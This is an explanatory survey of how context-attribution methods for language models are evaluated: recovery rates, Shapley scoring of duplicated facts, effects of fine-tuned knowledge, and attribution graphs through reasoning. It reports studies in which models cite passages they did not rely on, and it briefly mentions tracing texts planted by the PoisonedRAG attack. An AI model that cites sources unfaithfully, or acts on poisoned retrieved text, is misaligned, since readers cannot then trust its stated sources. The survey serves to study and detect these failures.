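The recovery rate is the share of the labelled tokens that appear among the highest-scored tokens:

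recovery rate = (labelled tokens among the top-scored tokens) / (all labelled tokens)

Pan, Liu and colleagues count the top 10% of the input. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this is a budget of 100. If the evidence consists of 40 tokens and 30 of them are in the top 100, the recovery rate is 0.75. (An appendix to the FlashTrace paper calls the same quantity "attribution coverage", but it is not the measure that Walker and Ewetz use.)

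The budget affects both the score of a random ranking and the highest possible score. With a budget of 10%, a random ranking recovers 10% of the evidence on average. If 160 of 1,000 tokens are evidence, even a perfect ranking with that budget recovers only 100 of them, or 62.5%. Tasks with more needles or longer chains have more labelled tokens, so their recovery rates may be lower partly because the highest possible score is lower.

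Some results fall well below the random level. In the FlashTrace evaluation, leave-one-out perturbation recovered between 1.1% and 6.0% of the evidence on the four variable-tracking tasks. A random ranking would have recovered more, so the method must have favored other parts of the prompt over the evidence.

The question and instructions are likely to rank high in an attribution. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, 200 of them in the question and instructions and 800 in the passage, and a test checks how many of the passage's 40 evidence tokens rank in the top 10%. If the question and instructions take 80 of the top 100 places, only 20 remain for the passage, so the attribution can recover at most half of the evidence tokens. If the test ranks only passage tokens, the top 10% has 80 places, enough for all 40. Ranking only passage tokens seems fairer, because a model does rely on its question,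 and a faithful attribution should not score lower for reflecting that.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rescored FlashTrace's released examples, making only passage tokens eligible on variable tracking. On the task with three chains, information flow routes recovered 81.2% of the evidence, compared with 13.6% in the FlashTrace paper, and overtook FlashTrace. Both evaluations used Qwen 3 8B and a 10% budget. Both papers report 47.1% for information flow routes on the needle task with two queries, so the method itself probably did not change. The set of eligible tokens most likely explains the difference on the three-chain task.

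Liang and colleagues also raised the budget to 20% for chains of six assignments and 30% for chains of ten. For HotpotQA, they replaced token recovery with an all-or-nothing score. They ranked sentences by the sum of their positive token scores and selected from the top until adding the next sentence would take the selection past 30% of the passage. An example scored 1 if the selection included every supporting fact and 0 otherwise. Summing favours long sentences, since 40 tokens with an average score of 0.01 outrank 10 tokens with an average of 0.03. Results from these tests are not comparable with recovery rates at a 10% budget.

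### Whether labels can stand in for faithfulness

The case for planted evidence is strongest when the answer is arbitrary, such as a made-up number that appears in only one place in the prompt. The model cannot have learned the number in training, so if it answers correctly, it must have used the needle. An attribution that misses the needle has therefore left out the number's source, even if it is accurate about direct effects.

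This argument requires a correct answer, so the recovery rate can only be measured on examples the model answers correctly, a restriction that deletion tests do not need. After filtering, Pan, Liu and colleagues had 66 examples for HotpotQA and more than the 100 they sampled for each of the other tasks. The test also avoids the circularity objection, since the labels do not come from the ablations that some attribution methods are designed to predict.

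The argument is weaker when the model can get the answer another way. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, so a model may have learned some of the facts in training, and Trinh and colleagues found that existing attribution methods fail when the context overlaps with what the model has already learned. A question meant to require two paragraphs may also be answerable from one. MoreHopQA extends existing questions to make such shortcuts harder, for example by asking for the date one week after a person's birth instead of the birth date.

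Variable tracking can have shortcuts too. In a prompt with a single chain, every variable has the same value. A model asked for the last variable's value could copy it from the first assignment and ignore the links in between. A faithful attribution would then highlight just that assignment and recover only a small part of the labelled evidence.

Researchers can check for some shortcuts by removing part of the evidence a question requires. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses HotpotQA's annotations to replace one key supporting fact with an irrelevant one, then checks manually that the context no longer contains enough information. If a model still gives the right answer, it did not need the missing fact. HotpotQA's label for that fact would then be misleading about how the model reached its answer, even though it correctly describes what the question requires.

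Even when the model uses all the evidence, it may not use every labelled token equally. The needles share most of their wording and differ in the key and the number. If these take up 5 of a needle's 12 tokens, an attribution that highlights only them recovers 42% of the evidence. A sentence-level method that gives all 12 tokens the same high score recovers 100%, so it gets a higher recovery rate by being less precise.

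An attribution method can also achieve a high recovery rate without examining the model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing outputs to training data, criticises earlier benchmarks because their labelled evidence often shared words with the statements it supported, so simple text matching did well on them. Needle tasks have the same problem. The question contains the key, the answer contains the number, and the needle contains both, so word matching would find the needle whether or not the model had used it.

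Recovery and deletion tests measure different things, so they can disagree about the same attributions. On the needle task with eight queries, Liang and colleagues report that DeltaTrace recovered 13.6% of the evidence and information flow routes only 1.2%. Yet information flow routes had the better RISE deletion score, 0.371 compared with 0.429 for DeltaTrace (lower is better). The deletion test uses the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning, which can depend on text that nobody labelled as evidence. Neither result therefore shows that the other is wrong.

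If an attribution misses an arbitrary number that the model reported correctly, that is therefore good evidence of an omission, but finding the number is much weaker evidence of faithfulness. Labels based on what a particular model used would be better than labels based on what the task requires. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses such labels to test models' own statements about their sources. It gives a model a piece of information that points to some answer, determines whether it influenced the model's answer, and compares this with what the model reports relying on. Leaving out an influential piece is an omission, and naming one that had no influence is a false attribution. A model that names every piece, no piece or random pieces scores 0.50, so this measure does not reward uninformative answers the way attribution coverage can.

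### Correct citations that may not be faithful

Tests against labels would count a citation as a success if the cited document supports the statement, however the model arrived at it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe two further conditions for a faithful citation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the conference version of their study of Command R+. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach the same statement by another route. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. Their planting experiment tests the second condition.

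Wallat and colleagues used 1,444 questions that people had asked a search engine, and gave the model five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. Command R+ first predicted which passages were relevant and which it would cite, then wrote its answer without citations and again with them. The cited pieces of text had a median length of four tokens, so they were usually names or short phrases. The researchers planted these phrases in other passages and discarded cases in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer.

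| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Statement reappeared | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The headline finding, that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, comes from the second row. This figure is the rate at which the model cited an altered passage under the most favourable of three conditions. It is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

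In one case, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. Wallat and colleagues then added his name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as the original two.

To check whether the altered passages lacked the necessary information, the researchers gave the model each cited altered passage on its own. In the 273 cases from the second row, the model produced the original statement 57 times, compared with 111 times when it had all the passages it originally cited. The altered passages were clearly less useful, but in those 57 cases the added phrase may have acted as a hint, or the model may have answered from memory.

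The experiment is less direct evidence about correct citations than the paper's title suggests. A passage about Nixon does not support a claim about *Rocky*, so citing it is incorrect as well as unfaithful. Extending the result to correct citations requires an inference. If matching words can lead a model to cite a passage that does not support the statement, they may also be what leads it to cite one that does. That citation would be correct, so a test against labels would not detect that it was unfaithful.

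Khan and Bhuyan strengthened part of this inference with a control. When they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question but planted nothing in it, their models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the planted words were responsible for nearly all the citations of such passages. They also point out that the model may have cited the altered passage simply because it was following its instructions. The prompt told it to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the answer.

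## Tests where the model already knows the answer or the context repeats it

Removal tests are unreliable when the model can get a fact from more than one place, either because the prompt repeats it or because the model learned it in training. Deleting one passage that states the fact barely changes the output, so removal-based attribution methods give that passage a score near zero, and a metric that also removes sources will not detect the problem.

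Cohen-Wang and colleagues listed both prior knowledge and repeated context among ContextCite's limitations, but treated only repetition as a failure, because repetition breaks the additive model's linearity assumption. When the model answers from what it learned in training, they considered a low score for a supporting passage unintuitive but correct, whereas Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful.

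### Two copies of one fact

Suppose passages A and B both give the year a museum opened, and the model answers with that year. These illustrative log-probabilities compare a model that had never learned the year with one that had:

| Passages in the prompt | Model that had not learned the year | Model that had |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| A only | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B only | −0.1 | −0.1 |
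| Neither | −3.5 | −0.2 |

Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of 0 for both models. The top-1 drop is also 0, whichever copy a method ranks first.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by adding the sources one at a time in every possible order. A source's score is the average change when it arrives:

scoreᵢ = average over all orders of [U(earlier sources and i) − U(earlier sources)]

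Here U is the quantity being explained, such as the response's log-probability. For the first model, passage A raises U by 3.4 if it is added before B and by 0 if it is added after, so its score is the average, 1.7. B's score is the same, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 3.4. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, point out that leave-one-out scores may not add up to the full effect and give too little credit to duplicated evidence.

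For the second model, each passage has a Shapley value of only 0.05. Averaging over orders accounts for repetition but not for stored knowledge, because changing the prompt cannot remove what the model has learned.

Splitting the credit equally is not the only option. *TracLLM* (2025) takes the largest of a text's measured contributions instead of the average, because each contribution depends heavily on what else is in the input. ContextCite's approach gives yet another answer. If every subset of sources is equally likely, an additive least-squares fit gives a source its average effect when added to a random subset of the others. One of n copies has an effect only when all the others are absent, so its score is 3.4/2ⁿ⁻¹. For a model that had not learned the year, the four rules give these scores:

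| Scoring rule | Each of two copies | Each of five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Additive fit to random ablations | 1.7 | 0.21 |
| Shapley value | 1.7 | 0.68 |
| TracLLM's maximum | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The additive fit here uses log-probabilities for simplicity. ContextCite's penalty on large weights could reduce the 0.21 to zero. With five copies, TracLLM's scores add up to 17, five times the actual effect.

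Computing the exact Shapley value requires a measurement for every subset of sources, or 64 measurements for six documents and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) keeps the number of sources small by applying it to whole retrieved documents.

### A redundancy score that is also called RISE

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repetition should receive no credit, because if an explanation credits every copy, a reader may think that several independent sources agreed. They are especially concerned about malicious instructions that enter a model's context or memory and are then repeated there.

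Their method is called RISE, for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. It is unrelated to the RISE deletion score. Its formula is

scoreᵢ = I(source i; output | all other sources) / (sum of the same quantity over all sources)

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much you learn about the output from source i when you already have the other sources. It is zero if the other sources contain everything relevant in source i.

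In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, a person asks three people for directions. The first two say to turn left, the third says to turn right, and the person turns left. The researchers want an explanation to credit the first adviser and give almost nothing to the second, who only repeated the advice. But the formula gives both a score of zero, because each one's advice adds nothing once the other's is known. The researchers prove that this happens with exact duplicates and present it as an advantage.

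The proof conflicts with another of their results, that adding a redundant source leaves the scores of the original sources unchanged. Copying a useful source lowers its score from a positive number to zero, so the method, like leave-one-out, misses useful sources that are duplicated.

The experiments are small, and one of them is consistent with this. On 30 examples with GPT-2 and partly overlapping passages, the new method and leave-one-out scored the same on both measures: 3.79 for the gap between the effects of removing high-ranked and low-ranked units, and 0.0139 for the index of credit split between overlapping passages. In another test, on 20 examples, the new method split less credit between duplicates than perturbation did (0.50 compared with 0.73, where lower is better), but attention split the least, at 0.29.

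### Adding knowledge to the weights

Public models rarely come with a full list of their training data, so it is hard to know which passages a model has already learned. Trinh and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning models on known text. They started with the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and two collections of related documents. They fine-tuned the models on one collection and held out the other.

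The resulting dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions with six passages each. For each question, a search retrieved ten candidate passages from each collection. GPT-4o rated them for relevance, and the three rated highest from each collection went into the context. GPT-4o then joined the six shuffled passages into one readable document while keeping track of where each came from.

Fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen 3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. Qwen's result is very high for a model that has only read related documents. Trinh and colleagues describe the questions and correct answers as drawn from the training text, so the model may have learned some answers directly and would not need either the learned or the unseen passages to give them.

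They then compared the attributions for each model before and after fine-tuning, using four measures. The first, the base-model context attribution score (BCS), uses only the original model. It combines the usefulness and necessity of the k highest-scored passages:

usefulness = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / gain

necessity = (accuracy with all six − accuracy without the top k) / gain

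BCS = √(usefulness × necessity)

The gain is the accuracy with all six passages minus the accuracy with none. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly with no context, 60% with all six passages, 58% with only the top two and 56% without the top two. Usefulness is 0.8, necessity is 0.4 and BCS is 0.57.

The second measure, cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC), compares the ranking of the passages before fine-tuning with the ranking afterwards. It uses a formula called rank-biased overlap:

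CAC = (1 − ρ) × Σ ρ^(d−1) × (share of the top d passages that both rankings have in common)

The sum runs over the depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The main results use ρ = 0.5, which gives agreement on the top passage a weight of one half, agreement on the top two a weight of one quarter, and each further depth half the weight of the one before.

The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, which is low if either of them is low:

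APS = 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC)

In the example, a CAC of 0.4 would give an APS of 0.47.

Source separation precision (SSP) tests whether the scores reveal which passages the model had learned:

SSP = correctly labelled passages / all passages

The test covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model does not. Attribution methods don't label passages as unseen or learned, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule to each method for assigning these labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as unseen if it has at least one sixth of the total positive score, which is an equal share here, and as learned otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depends on how well the model can produce the response without context.

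### What changed after fine-tuning

The main results were as follows, with APS averaged over k = 1, 2 and 3:

| Method | CAC, Llama 3 8B | CAC, Qwen 3 8B | CAC, Qwen 3 32B | APS, Llama 3 8B | APS, Qwen 3 8B | APS, Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
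| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The consistency values range from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would have an average CAC of about 0.31, so the lowest values are close to what unrelated rankings would give. But CAC depends so heavily on the top passage that swapping the first two, with the other four unchanged, lowers it to about 0.48.

Low consistency could also have causes other than the added knowledge. ContextCite's scores depend on which ablations it samples, and if most passages score near zero, small random errors can reorder them. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would show how much of the change comes from the added knowledge.

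The change in the scores themselves is clearer evidence. After fine-tuning, scores generally fell for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the response's log-probability. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal vectors, changed only slightly.

APS ranks the methods differently from the top-k drop and LDS. In the same study, ContextCite had the highest LDS in every setting and AttriBoT usually had the highest top-1 drop, but TracLLM had the best average APS on both Qwen models and tied with ContextCite on Llama. Trinh and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based metrics are not enough on their own. However, they measured the top-k drop and LDS on different datasets than APS, so some of the disagreement may come from the questions instead of the metrics.

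The design of APS may also favour TracLLM. TracLLM's scores take into account how much a passage helps when added to an empty context, and usefulness at k = 1 measures how much the top passage helps on its own. This resembles the circularity that Trinh and colleagues criticise in other metrics.

The accuracy measurements on Llama also look fragile. Every usefulness and necessity value for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This would follow if the six passages together added only eight correct answers, so that one question would change either measure by 0.125. The values for Qwen 3 8B fit a gain of 43 answers, which is larger but still small.

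Source separation was close to chance (0.5) for every method, and the best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. The labelling rules do not fully explain this, because trying every possible threshold on the scores of the two 8-billion-parameter models also gave results near chance.

However, even a perfectly faithful attribution could score badly on this test. Suppose only one of the six passages affects the answer, and it is unseen. AttriBoT's rule would correctly label that passage as unseen, but it would label the other five as learned when two of them are also unseen, so SSP would be 4/6, or 0.67. If the one influential passage were learned, SSP would be 0.33. The test also keeps only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without any passages, so removing either a learned or an unseen passage may have little effect. The result does show that ordinary attribution scores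 can't be used to tell whether the model had already learned a passage.

### Whether a low score is an error

The argument that these scores are unfaithful depends on a premise behind CAC. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that contributes to an answer still does so when the model also has the knowledge in its weights, so the passage's attribution should not change.

By the behavioural standard of faithfulness, the attribution score should change if the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage. Removing the passage would then have almost no effect on the model's output, so a near-zero score is correct. A method that gave the original and fine-tuned models the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them. Trinh and colleagues describe an attribution score as "a property of the context-model pair", which fits this reading better than it fits their premise.

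Their objection is stronger as a warning about how to interpret low scores. In their example, a page of software documentation correctly says that a function works in one version of a library. Because the model already knows this, the page gets a low score, as would an unrelated page. Anyone who treats a low score as a sign of irrelevance could discard the evidence needed to check the answer.

Two further measurements help distinguish the possible causes. Removing all the passages that state the fact, rather than one at a time, tests for repetition. In the museum example, this lowers the log-probability by 3.4 for the model that had not learned the year, even though each leave-one-out score is zero. If removing them all has little effect, asking the question without any context shows whether the model already knew the answer.

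A test can also use facts that the model could not have learned. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark of how stored knowledge affects reasoning over a document, includes factual passages, fictitious passages, and passages with some facts replaced. Its prompt tells the model to use only the document and to answer "Cannot be determined" if the document does not contain enough information. Running an attribution method on matching factual and fictitious passages would show how much stored knowledge lowers the scores.

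Under the internal standard, the model may also have used the passage even though it did not need it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer. They built examples with only one available source of knowledge. If a model could recall a name without the passage, they removed the name from the text so that the model had to use memory; otherwise, they left it in. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two cases using the hidden states. The best probes had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.96.

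When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, a probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. The probe classified 92% of answers as coming from memory when the passage was irrelevant, so it was not merely detecting that a passage was present. If these classifications are correct, a removal score near zero often means that the model used the passage but could have answered without it.

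The 87.1% warrants some caution. When Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer's words in an unrelated passage, the probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%, so it responds partly to the presence of those words, which also appear in any relevant passage that contains the answer. The probe also learned only from cases with a single source, so its labels for cases with two sources are extrapolations.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, also looked inside the model because a model can produce the same text by reading or by recall. They compared hidden states with and without a passage to try to identify passages that the model had probably seen in training. Across nine models, their classifier had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, while methods based on the passage's likelihood reached only 0.55 to 0.60. But a model that has seen a passage in training may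 still read it in the prompt, so Yu and colleagues say their method cannot certify which source produced a particular answer.

### Which uses need which reading

The behavioural reading is usually the right one for debugging a system. If a company updates a document and the model's answer stays the same, a low score correctly indicates that the answer did not depend on the document. A high score based on whether the passage supports the answer would hide the problem.

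Pruning a prompt also depends on the effects of removal, but scores for individual sources can be misleading when facts repeat. Each copy of the museum's opening year has a leave-one-out score of zero, so either one can be deleted safely, but deleting both loses the answer. A pruning system should therefore recalculate the scores after each deletion or test groups of sources together.

When an investigator is looking for malicious text, an attacker may have planted several passages that each produce the same false answer. Leave-one-out may then miss all of them, and splitting the credit makes each one look less important. TracLLM's maximum is better suited to this task, where double counting does little harm. In one test on Natural Questions, TracLLM identified 89% of the malicious texts planted by an attack called PoisonedRAG.

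A reader who wants to verify a statement needs corroborative attribution, which finds supporting text whether or not the model relied on it. Contributive scores can still help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge the correctness of its own answers on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and its judgments were better when it was given only ContextCite's top sources instead of the whole context. But if the model answered from memory, those sources may not include the supporting passage, and a true statement could look unsupported. Trinh and colleagues raise a similar concern about SelfCite, which uses removal effects as a reward when training models to cite. This reward could make a model less likely to cite good evidence for things it already knows.

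Paying publishers for their contributions to an answer requires a rule for sharing credit. Under leave-one-out, two publishers that supplied the same fact would both receive nothing. With Shapley values based on removal, they would split the payment, but they would receive almost nothing for facts the model could already state without the context, even if those facts came from their text in its training data.

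MaxShapley scores sources without removing any of them. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources for one point is the highest rating in the set, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to calculate. If two sources have ratings of 0.6 and 1.0, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger source gets the remaining 0.4, so their scores are 0.3 and 0.7. On questions that Patel and colleagues had relabelled by hand, the top-scored sources closely matched the relevant ones.

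These ratings depend on the text of the sources and the answer, so a publisher can earn credit even if the model answered from memory. They measure corroborative attribution, not what the model relied on, though they may be a reasonable basis for payment.

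## How an attribution graph carries influence through generated text

When a model reasons in steps, its answer often depends more on its own earlier sentences than on the prompt, so row attribution can discard most of the influence that matters.

Pan, Liu and colleagues measured how much attribution the generated text receives. They gave Qwen 3 8B a retrieval task from RULER and had it answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning. It answered correctly both ways. They used AttnLRP to explain the answer tokens. With reasoning, the share of attribution on generated tokens rose from about 80% to more than 90%, and the recovery rate for the labelled evidence fell from 26% to 9%, about what a random ranking would achieve. The ranking excluded generated tokens, so recovery fell because the evidence ranked lower relative to the rest of the prompt.

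The same thing happens in long conversations. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance field in a booking record, and the agent had combined these two facts a few turns earlier. A single attribution of the promise gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which does not mention insurance.

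Tokengeist takes the three highest-scored turns, repeats the attribution for each one that the model wrote, and continues until it reaches turns from outside the model. On 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, this method raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models. Returning more turns automatically raises that share, but scores on a measure that also penalises wrong links rose by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention-based methods. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample.

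### Building the graph

Tokengeist selects a few turns at each step, whereas CAGE gives every earlier token or sentence a weight and adds up all the routes back to the prompt. It works with any base method and has five steps:

1. Run the base method for every generated token, scoring everything that came before it, including earlier generated tokens. Each set of scores becomes a row of a table.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
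3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to 1.
4. Add up the influence along all paths through the graph.
5. Read off the prompt's scores in the row for the explained token. If the explanation covers several tokens, add their rows.

If T is the table of raw scores, steps 2 and 3 produce the matrix A:

A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(T_ik, 0)

In the graph's adjacency matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the weight of the edge from token j to token i. The rows for prompt tokens contain only zeros because the graph does not explain the prompt.

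The influence along a path is the product of its edge weights. For example, if an answer draws 0.5 on a generated sentence that draws 0.4 on a prompt sentence, this path contributes 0.2. Multiplying A by itself adds up these products for all paths with two edges, A³ does the same for three edges, and so on. The total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series has a finite number of terms, because every edge runs from an earlier token to a later one and no path can loop.

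Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single row of Y that, read literally, contains only the first two terms of the sum. Suppose an answer depended only on a second reasoning sentence, which depended only on a first, which depended only on the prompt. The formula would then give the prompt a score of zero. Their iterative procedure gives the full sum if it updates the weights at each step, so the difference is probably only in the notation.

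The experiments use sentences as nodes. When a base method scores tokens, the score between two sentences is the average over all token pairs across them. Averaging removes the advantage that long sentences have when scores are summed, but it also dilutes the score of a single important number in a long sentence. Perturbation methods can avoid this step by replacing whole sentences.

Including every path matters most when influence runs through many weak links. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, whose VTRACE method uses a similar sum, a model reasons about a picture of an officer. Direct attribution ranks the officer's cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd.

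### Why the prompt scores sum to one

The prompt scores for any single generated token sum to 1. The first generated token can draw only on the prompt, so its row already has this property. The second divides its weight between the prompt and the first token, and everything it assigns to the first token passes back to the prompt. The argument repeats for each later token. If the prompt scores of all earlier generated tokens sum to 1, then

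prompt total = weight on the prompt + (weight on generated tokens × 1) = 1

A random walk gives the same result. The walk starts at the explained token and repeatedly steps back to an earlier token, chosen with probability equal to its edge weight. It must eventually reach the prompt, and the score of a prompt token is the probability that the walk ends there.

If an explanation covers three generated tokens, the prompt scores sum to 3. The formula is undefined for a row with no positive scores, since it would divide by zero.

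### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, p1 and p2, and the model writes two more, g1 and g2. After normalisation, the weights are:

| Explained sentence | p1 | p2 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| g2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Row attribution explains g2 with the scores 0.1 and 0.3, so it ranks p2 first. The graph adds the influence that passed through g1:

- p1: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58
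- p2: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

p1 therefore ranks first in the graph. Whether the order changes depends on how strongly g2 relies on g1. If the direct weights on p1 and p2 stay in a ratio of one to three, p1 overtakes p2 once the weight on g1 exceeds about 0.45.

In the marble problem, row attribution of "That makes 19." gives the three prompt sentences scores of 0.03, 0.00 and 0.02. CAGE gives them 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46, which identifies the two sentences that supplied 12 and 7. The CAGE scores are shares of influence, so unlike the row attribution scores, they do not measure how far the log-probability would fall.

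### The assumptions behind the graph

The path formula assumes that influence passes through each sentence in fixed proportions, that it is never negative, and that none of it is lost. Walker and Ewetz defend all three assumptions as modelling choices.

An attribution graph passes influence back through a generated sentence in the proportions in which that sentence received it. This linear assumption can fail when a sentence carries more than one fact. Suppose the model writes "Mara has 12 marbles and the shop opens at 9," drawing equally on two prompt sentences. It then writes "So she can't buy more before 9," which relies only on the opening hour. The graph still gives each prompt sentence 0.5. Using tokens as nodes would reduce the problem, because "12" and "9" would have separate rows.

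Walker and Ewetz say that they do not intend to approximate the full nonlinearity of a transformer. They point out that interpretability methods such as LIME and integrated gradients also use linear approximations, and argue that these reveal the main factors behind a model's behaviour. These precedents offer only limited support because both methods approximate a single prediction. CAGE multiplies together estimates from separate generation steps, so an error in one edge affects every path that uses it.

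Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero, so a source that opposed the answer looks the same as one that had no effect. They accept that negative values can be informative, but say that passing them through the graph makes scores unstable in size, alternate in sign and cancel out. In one of their examples, negative weights erase the influence of important prompt sentences.

Signs are also hard to interpret along a path. If p1 made g1 less probable and g1 made g2 less probable, the product of the two weights is positive, so p1 would appear to support g2. But the model still generated g1, which made g2 less probable.

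Signed scores cause less trouble in methods that do not multiply weights between sentences. Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, compares the response's log-probability under the original prompt with its log-probability when end-of-sequence tokens replace all the sources. It divides the difference into positive and negative source scores that add up to that difference. If the difference is 3, two sources might have scores of 4 and −1.

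The raw scores need some kind of normalisation. In the marble problem, the scores along the path from sentence 1 to the answer are 4.00 and 3.20. Their product is 12.8, more than three times the fall in the log-probability of the whole response when sentence 1 is removed. Longer paths can produce even larger numbers. Walker and Ewetz show this growth in one example, and in most of their tests, removing the constraints made CAGE's deletion scores worse. They also compare normalisation with attention rollout, a method that assumes information is conserved from layer to layer.

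However, dividing each row by its sum discards the strength of the evidence. Raw scores of 4 and 1 become 0.8 and 0.2, and so do raw scores of 0.04 and 0.01. The graph also has no node for knowledge the model learned in training. If the model already knew the answer and the prompt barely mattered, normalisation would still make the prompt scores sum to 1, so that sum is not evidence that the prompt fully explains the answer.

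VTRACE, by Yuan and colleagues, instead normalises all weights by dividing them by the largest one in the matrix, and multiplies each path by a factor γ for every edge it contains. Rows with weak scores then remain weak, but the result depends on γ. In the worked example, this rule ranks p1 first if γ is above about 0.44 and p2 first if it is lower.

### What a fixed-response test can detect

The analysis in this subsection follows from the definitions and is not an experimental result. When a researcher removes a prompt sentence but keeps the reasoning, the sentence's influence on the answer could in principle have taken three routes:

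- The model reads the prompt sentence while producing the answer.
- The model reads its reasoning, whose hidden states contain information from the prompt sentence.
- The prompt sentence changes which words the model writes in its reasoning, and the model then reads those words.

Fixed-response scoring blocks the last route, because the words stay the same, but it leaves the other two open. Liang and colleagues note that the hidden representations of the response tokens can still change when the model reads a different prompt. In the marble problem, the working still contains "12" after sentence 1 is removed, but the model recomputes the vectors for that token, and they may no longer carry the same information about Mara's marbles. A leave-one-out score for the answer is therefore "direct" only with respect to the text, and it can include influence that passed through the hidden representations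 of the reasoning.

An attribution graph is supposed to include the route through the wording. A test that scores only the answer while keeping the reasoning measures something narrower, so it can favour row attribution even when the graph is right about the total influence. The following falls in log-probability would produce the weights in the worked example, if removing g1 also lowered the log-probability of g2 by 3.0:

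| Text scored | Fall without p1 | Fall without p2 |
|---|---|---|
| g1 only | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| g2 only | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole response | 4.5 | 2.5 |

For the same model and the same two attributions, which one has the better ranking depends on the text the test scores. If the test scores only g2, removing p2 has the larger effect, so row attribution of g2 has the better ranking. If it scores the whole response, removing p1 has the larger effect, so the graph has the better ranking.

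A higher score for the graph on the whole response does not prove that its paths are correct. The log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of g1 and g2, so row attribution of both sentences with leave-one-out gives 4.5 and 2.5, the exact effects of the two removals. If the method and the test remove text in the same way, no graph can score higher than this on the top-1 drop. A graph could still do better on a full deletion curve, because sources can interact once several are missing. Any comparison that scores the reasoning should therefore include row attribution of the whole response and of the answer as separate baselines.

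The two can be very similar, as in the marble problem. Row attribution of the whole response gave scores of 4.03, 0.10 and 3.52, which are 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46 as shares of their total. The graph's scores for the final sentence alone are the same to two decimals. They are so close because the response has only one sentence of working and the answer depends on it almost entirely.

They would differ if the reasoning contained something the answer did not use. Suppose the model also writes "The shop opens at 9, but that doesn't matter." Removing the sentence about the shop would make this remark much less probable, and could lower the probability of the whole response more than removing any other sentence. A graph that correctly explained the answer would give the shop sentence a low score, and would therefore do worse on a whole-response test.

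Measuring the total influence on the answer requires the model to write new reasoning after the prompt changes. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning r that the model might write:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

A researcher can estimate this by sampling many responses. Using one prompt to generate the reasoning and another to generate the answer would separate the routes. With illustrative probabilities, the results for the marble problem might be:

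| Prompt when writing the reasoning | Prompt when answering | Probability of "19" |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0.88 |
| Full | Without sentence 1 | 0.87 |
| Without sentence 1 | Full | 0.12 |
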